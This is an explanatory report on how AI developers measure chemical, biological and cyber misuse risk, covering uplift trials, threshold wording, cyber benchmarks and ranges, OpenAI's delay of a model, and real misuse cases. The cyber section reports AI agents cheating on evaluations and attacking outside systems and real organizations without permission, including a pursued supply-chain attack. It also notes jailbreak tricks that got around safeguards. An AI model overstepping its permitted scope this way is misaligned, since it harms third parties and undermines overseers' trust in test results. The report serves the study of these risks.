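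The trial could overstate real uplift because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, let people work on the tasks separately and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory and combine all the steps. The trial could also understate real uplift, since a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. It is not known which effect is larger.

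Later trials have mostly tested people at a computer. In one, novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them, a much larger effect than any found in the laboratory. Anthropic's trials with biologists also graded written work. They are useful evidence that newer models help trained people plan, but they do not show what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a late-2026 model. METR recommends repeating trials like Hong and colleagues' about every six months.

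### When help becomes substitution

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A model originally met the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert teams with moderate resources. Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model meets the threshold if it could "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, although its August Risk Report discusses the "updated threshold" in a section on changes to the policy.

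The wording matters because a model might save an expert team months of work but still be unable to do the job of the team's rarest specialist. Anthropic described a case close to this when it assessed Mythos 5, after the change. It judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

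Under the original wording, that statement would have been hard to reconcile with a rating below the threshold. It might still have been possible, because significant uplift counts toward CB-2 only if the weapon could cause catastrophic damage. The new wording is more definite, since "significantly" has no obvious measure, but few people in the world could help to test whether a model meets the new standard.

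MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on the next model, Mythos 5.1, raised this problem, noting that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could find was from May 2026, before Mythos 5 or 5.1. Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold.

Anthropic has since reached the same verdict on two more models:

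- **Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise".
- **Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026).** Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

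Mowshowitz's doubt matters because these verdicts depend on finding faults in the current model. These faults can show that the model is not yet a substitute for an expert, but not how much progress would remove them. But the rating has less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for other recent models, without waiting for a CB-2 rating.

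### One attacker and one kind of weapon

Critics also object that developers use one scenario, a lone attacker with a pandemic virus, to represent every other weapon and attacker. If so, even a perfect test of that scenario would leave most kinds of chemical and biological attack unmeasured.

The criticism is strongest for chemical weapons. Reed and colleagues list twelve chemical and biological benchmarks or variants, but mention chemistry in the description of only one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical evaluations and safeguards and about nine on biology. OpenAI also uses its biological results as an indicator of chemical risk, so a company could rate a model on chemical weapons with little direct evidence. Succeeding with a virus requires different materials and skills from succeeding with a chemical agent.

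The criticism about attackers is partly out of date. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams, and some of the company's trials use people with doctorates. But the largest laboratory trial tested only novices and, according to METR's account, directly addressed a single threat model. Trials with experts would be harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is difficult to define for a weapon that nobody has made. They would also need closer supervision, because the research itself could be dangerous.

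A trial with novices can miss a model's effect on people with more training. Suppose that 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and ten trained teams each have a 1 in 100 chance. Each group accounts for 0.1 expected attacks, or 0.2 in total. If a new model doubles the teams' chances but doesn't help the novices, the expected number of attacks rises by half, to 0.3, yet even a perfect trial with novices would show no effect.

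One case for starting with the lone attacker is that a contagious virus could cause far more deaths than most other weapons, and beginners greatly outnumber experts. METR's account also suggests that the trial is informative about other threats, because models that score well on tests in one field tend to score well in others. But this correlation is between benchmark scores, and the trial showed that these can be a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

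### What real use can add

Only attempts at real harm would test the whole chain, and they provide little evidence so far. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Anthropic described these users as scientists, and a threat model that assumes the attacker is a beginner would leave such people out.

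The case does not show how much the models contributed or whether anyone intended to make a weapon, only that the work "could support" one. Anthropic blocked the users, so nobody could see how far they would have got. When a developer stops misuse, it therefore loses some of the evidence that would show whether its tests were right.

### Often measured, seldom measured well

Premise 3 is largely correct for biology. Developers often measure what models know but have much less evidence on whether that knowledge helps someone build a weapon. For chemistry, even the basic measurements are sparse.

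Developers can adopt strong safeguards even when their tests are weak. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 were largely justified, even though the tests did not show that the model could help a novice make a weapon. If developers add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, better tests might sometimes allow them to use fewer.

Within biology, too, companies tend to measure what is easiest to measure. Benchmarks dominate partly because a company can run them in the days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. A trial with novices doesn't necessarily cost more than a benchmark. METR puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled staff were scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of focused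 work.

METR's proposal to run trials alongside benchmarks would help only if companies can act on late results. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem six months after release. But if a developer has published the weights, it cannot change the copies people already have.

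## What cyber evaluations measure, and how they compare with real attacks

Cyber testers can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it gets in, whereas tests of biological risk have to stop well short of a weapon. Real cyberattacks are also common, so researchers can compare test results with a record of them. Cyber is therefore the best area for checking premise 3, the claim that the measurements are less informative about real risk than they appear.

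### Flags, flaws and practice networks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a "flag", usually a short piece of text, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts these tasks by difficulty, and no model could complete its expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. A high score shows that a model has particular hacking skills, but not that it can combine them. These tasks also always have a way in, while a real target may not.

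Vulnerability tests use real software. In some, the model gets a known flaw and has to show that an attacker could use it. In others, it has to find flaws that the software's makers don't know about, called zero-days. These tests are much closer to the risk itself than a biology quiz is, because a zero-day found in a test is a real weakness in a product people use. The tests leave out the other parts of an attack, such as choosing a victim, staying hidden, and turning access into money or damage.

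Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, cover more of an attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May 2026 a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first to finish "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

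Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. The attacker starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview can attack a well-defended system. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and a live response to intrusions.

No test of this kind measures what attackers want, because the model attacks on the tester's instructions. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. If most attackers want money or secrets, a model that could shut down a power grid might mainly lead to more theft.

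### Results from 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two tests in the table.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
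| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion. A model has little need for evasion on a range without defenders, so scores on such ranges probably overstate what the model could do to a company with a good security team.

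OpenAI's own experts found more. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents, but no advice. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Irregular meant the same thing by "hardened".

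Several older tests have stopped being useful. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark it had used to assess High capability because both were saturated. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

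AISI has had similar trouble measuring the pace of progress. It estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI could no longer tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI got usable figures only by limiting how much text a model could process per task, because it found that success rates without the limit were too high for the calculation to work.

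Testing a model on a practice network without defenders makes it look more dangerous than it is, while limiting the computing power it can use or giving it a test that is too easy hides part of its ability.

### Tests that became attacks

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes a score harder to interpret because the model may have reached the flag without the skill the task was meant to measure. But a model that gets around the limits of a test may be showing another hacking skill.

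Some models went further and attacked outsiders. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. During a routine cyber test at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets a supplier in order to reach its users.

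OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The situations differed, so both results can be right, but a clean score in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. OpenAI itself cautions that passing its tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

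These incidents count against premise 3 because they confirm that the tested skills work on real targets. But they also lend it some support. Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, so the agents that were had not reached the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during all development.

### What attackers used AI for

A model's skill is easier to measure than its contribution to an attack. Anthropic can see part of that contribution because it has records of what banned users asked its Claude models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

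Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. AISI's ranges start inside the network, so they test a stage of the attack for which few of these people used AI.

That may be changing. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also moved toward tasks that imply they had already broken in. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

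The number of techniques an attacker used was a weak indicator of danger. The only actor singled out for the maximum score of 100 was the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of the attack without waiting for instructions, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. Tests of separate skills would not measure this, but ranges come closer because they require a model to keep an attack going over many steps.

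Despite its size, the study cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because it covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities Anthropic could describe in detail. It also has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it can show what people asked Claude to do but not how much less damage they would have done without Claude.

The NCSC learns about real attacks from organizations that report them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's November 24 warning about a rise it had seen in several sectors since September. Attackers were combining software written for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". AI made attacks faster, larger in scale,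 more persistent and cheaper. Some of the rise could also reflect organizations becoming more alert to AI, because victims can't easily tell what an attacker was running.

The rise began the month OpenAI released Astra, but the NCSC links it to open models and resold access, not to Astra in particular.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best view of individual attacks, though the company chose these cases because they were notable. In one, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another, attackers got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In a third, attackers stole login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that one person can now run campaigns that would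 have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is direct evidence of uplift, but it rests on investigators' judgment of what the attackers could have done without AI.

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. It also thinks AI creating new exploits at scale is a smaller risk than AI helping attackers carry out every stage of an ordinary attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

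OpenAI's Critical threshold and its most demanding tests concern new flaws in hardened systems, but much of the damage in 2026 came from attacks that used weaker models and exploited known flaws.

### Frequent harm and severe harm

Individually, the attacks in these reports fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They involved data theft, extortion and spying. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC's cases resulted in downtime or a foothold for further intrusion. One possible exception is a suspected Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report, which targeted Ukraine's military and its drone suppliers. Stolen military secrets can lead to deaths, but those deaths would be hard to trace to a model.

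Smaller attacks could still add up. If each one cost its victim $1 million, it would take 200,000 of them to cause $200 billion in damage, roughly the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Only attacks that would not have happened without AI, and any damage AI added to other attacks, should count toward that total.

OpenAI's framework allows this way of counting because its definition of severe harm, unlike the one in California's law, does not require a single incident. It associates the High threshold with the danger that models will greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, which matches what the NCSC and Anthropic describe. The Critical threshold is for catastrophes that one attacker could cause alone.

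For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs many billions of dollars. No attack in these reports resembles any of the three. The financial intrusion might not meet OpenAI's own definition, since a "multibillion" dollar loss can be far below the hundreds of billions that the definition requires.

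The harm so far has therefore been frequent and moderate, though it can be ruinous for individual victims. This fits Anthropic's choice to leave cyber out of its core threat models better than OpenAI's choice to track it. However, a framework is meant to address harm before it happens, and one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

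### The delay of Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a cyber evaluation changing what a developer did. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act as an agent. OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government about the delay to Astra's release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

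On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

In August, OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest. This was consistent with its rule about halting the development of Critical models, because it had not yet given Astra that rating. By the time it did, the safeguards were ready. Sympathetic readers will say OpenAI acted before its rules required it, while skeptics will point out that OpenAI also decides when to rate a model Critical, and can wait until the consequences are manageable.

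Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI then planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a program for cyber defenders. The restrictions affected Astra's results in one of OpenAI's tests, which consists of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide what to fix first, and attackers can use them to break in. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

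Those numbers also show how much the safeguards hinder legitimate security work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its checks might stop long tasks unrelated to security.

The safeguards are imperfect. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring are supposed to catch much of the rest. Four outside companies found no way around the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find new tricks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then took steps to block them. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay and the restrictions prevented, because there was no unrestricted release for comparison.

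### How much warning the tests gave

Premise 3 is weaker for cyber than for biology, because a cyber tester can watch the model break into real software. The tests also served as an early warning, since they detected the jump in Astra's ability before its release, when OpenAI could still add safeguards.

The warning may be useful outside OpenAI. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for Astra, anyone could have a model with similar skills and no developer's restrictions between January and April 2027. Software makers and their customers can use the time before then to fix the flaws that such a model would find.

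Developers are right that attackers will use AI, but the criticism that they focus on what is easy to measure is partly right too. Their most demanding tests involve new flaws in difficult targets, where success is easy to verify. Those tests gave little indication of how much harm people would do with cheaper models and old weaknesses. Usage records and victims' reports are better evidence of that harm, but they become available only after attacks have started.

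## The argument that these risks deserve the most attention

Developers can admit that weapons and cyber misuse is easier to measure than most dangers and still defend the attention they give it. Their defense makes three claims: the harm would be extreme and hard to reverse, it could come soon, and a developer's own safeguards can prevent some of it. Each claim concerns one term in a simple rule for comparing risks:

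benefit of effort = probability × loss × share of risk removed

The probability is the chance of the disaster in a given year, the loss is the harm it would do, and the share removed is the fraction of the risk that a given amount of effort eliminates. A developer that follows the rule assigns its next hire to the work where that person would prevent the most expected harm. Measurability is not one of the three terms, but it can change the share removed.

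Anthropic made the first two claims in June 2026, when it proposed legislation for the most capable models. It asked governments to require tests for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It chose them because it considers the possible harm "severe, difficult to reverse", and plausible in the near term. It included automated research and development because this could speed up or amplify the other three.

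Loss of control and automated research can do harm without a malicious user, so Anthropic's reasons support attention to them as much as to weapons and cyber misuse. The list also includes cyber misuse, although Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. The company apparently applies a lower standard when deciding which risks the law should cover than when deciding which risks its own thresholds should cover.

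### What agreement among developers is worth

Developers can also point out that they agree with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers both loss of control and automated AI research. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

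According to the forum, safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be immediate or irreversible. These criteria are close to OpenAI's but don't require the risk to be measurable, so they don't directly support premise 2. But the forum adds that the chosen risks are especially well suited to safety engineering methods, such as defined thresholds and tests of safeguards. A critic would expect that fit if the available methods had influenced which risks were chosen.

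These companies borrowed from each other's frameworks. According to the forum, they also share information, attend the same workshops, and draw on the same outside researchers for their threat models. A mistake by one influential expert could therefore appear in all six frameworks. Pooling expertise may well have produced a better list than any one company would have made alone, but the list should count as closer to one well-informed opinion than to six independent ones.

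Some outside work has the same limitation. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how such an attack might come about, so that companies and governments can prevent it. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, explained its focus in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), saying that the kind of attack is fairly predictable because companies and government institutes are mainly concerned about biological, chemical and cyber risk. Because this analysis starts from the developers' concerns, it cannot confirm that they chose the right ones.

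### Extreme and hard to reverse

The case for severity is strongest for contagious pathogens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that engineered pathogens could surpass historical pandemics in scale and lethality. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that a lone attacker's virus would kill about 2.5 million people if it spread widely, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, so most of the chance to prevent harm comes before its release.

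One objection is that many other AI risks are severe too. In the study covered by PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risk categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030 if nothing changes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may be "over-indexing" on advanced misuse and neglecting harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms.

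Defenders answer that gradual harms leave time to respond. That is true of scams, which victims report and banks can learn to block. It is less true of harms that weaken a society's ability to correct itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Entrenched authoritarian rule might be as hard to reverse as an epidemic.

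Severity is a weaker argument for cyber misuse. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the same survey. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At that difference of $24 billion a year, the added losses would take more than eight years to reach $200 billion. Many respondents also expected deception through deepfakes and personalized messages to drive the increase, and tests of hacking skill do not measure this. The case for treating cyber misuse as catastrophic therefore depends on attacks such as disrupting a power grid, which are unlike those that cause most of these losses.

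### How likely, and how soon

The most direct evidence on the probability of a biological disaster comes from forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities and several for safeguards.

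| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%.

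A later survey suggests that people don't reason that way once a model has passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters after o3's result. The median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the slightly broader definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the first panel treated the virology test as a better sign of danger than it proved to be.

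The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold gap. Parry and colleagues then told them that models had not significantly helped the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates were also closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without new evidence.

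The two surveys give mixed support to the claim that the harm could come soon. Forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise but overestimated how much models would help novices. After learning the trial's result, they predicted that 7% of novices using models would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to only 11% by 2030.

To estimate the probability, Righetti divided an attack into stages. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the number of deaths per epidemic gives the expected deaths each year.

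He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people plan attacks. With no further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (range 1,200 to 305,000). Eleven reviewers put the chance at 0.6% and expected deaths at 8,000.

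Righetti's estimates are similar to those from the first survey, but the two sets are not fully independent. Righetti co-wrote the survey study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review of his model.

Weapons are less prominent in the institute's 2026 survey. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. If such an event happens, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponization of AI ranked lower, in the same tier as transportation accidents.

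This supports attention to cyber, but none of the seven frameworks compared earlier has a category for infrastructure errors. Defenders of the focus on weapons can reply that 50 deaths is a low threshold. A risk that is unlikely to cause the first such event can still account for more expected deaths than the others.

The same reasoning can also rank loss of control above weapons. The institute's median expert gave a 0.08% chance that, if AI progress is slow, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so that is roughly 650,000 expected deaths over about four and a half years. Righetti's 14,000 a year comes to 63,000 over the same period. The institute's figure may include engineered pandemics, and people judge such small chances poorly, so it does not prove that loss of control is worse. But anyone who ranks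 risks by severity has to consider the largest possible losses, which need not involve a human attacker.

### Materials, skill and intent

Skeptics doubt that a lack of information stops most would-be attackers. Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) describes current fears as part of a long history of hype. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney traveled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen suggests that the administration might have been more skeptical if it had known the record of non-state actors with such weapons.

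CTC Sentinel's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists have favored technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Both sides can draw on the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attempts at biological weapons failed even though it had money and trained scientists, but *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the cult to show what a similar group might achieve with AI's help.

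Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack. Half can find the information, 10% can get the materials and a laboratory, and 2% have the practical skill. If these obstacles are independent, one person could carry out the attack. A model that gives everyone the information raises the number only to two. A model that instead coaches people, raising the skilled share from 2% to 20%, raises the number to ten. The skeptics can therefore be right that information alone adds little risk and still underestimate the risk from AI, if models learn to teach skill.

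The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues seem to see skill as one obstacle among several. When they imagined a trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Intent is harder for a model to change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) advises against spending effort on estimating AI's effect on a step that something else limits, such as the number of people who begin an attack. But the risk can grow even if few people want to attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes Karnofsky's idea that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the skills to people who have only the intent. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Almost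 none of them would ever try, but the larger group could include more people who would.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, accepts the skeptics' description of the obstacles and draws a different lesson. An attacker still needs synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and AI has not removed those needs. To Panjabi, that shows where governments can act while action is still possible. He is watching for three signs that the barriers are weakening:

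- someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment
- someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires

An AI developer could miss the second of these entirely, because the DNA company or the laboratory would receive the order.

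Other skeptics would still focus on malicious users but give more attention to ordinary violence. Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as CBRN weapons. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram told her the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she describes its use in combat and daily operations. These accounts are better evidence of actual use by terrorists than anyone has for biology. She also cites a November finding by the US Government Accountability Office that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

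The reply to Breaking Defense depends on scale. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics. Conventional attacks that each kill 100 people would match that only if there were 120 more of them a year. However, his lower bound for total deaths with AI's help is 1,200, the equivalent of 12 such attacks. If the true figure is near that bound, conventional attacks could deserve similar attention, particularly if companies can easily prevent AI from helping with them.

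### Five cases of possible biological misuse

Surveys and models cannot show who is asking AI for help. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It did not claim that any of them meant harm.

The first case began in May, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Civilian researchers appeared to be behind the proposal, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

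In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models restricted this work to two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thought these two models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

The safeguards did less in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The safeguards also did little to hinder two researchers working on venoms and toxins. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects concerned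 new compounds that might become medicines.

The cases complicate the skeptics' argument about physical obstacles, because the obstacles that stop a beginner would not stop scientists who already have training and, in several cases, institutional support. But the cases provide little evidence of intent. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

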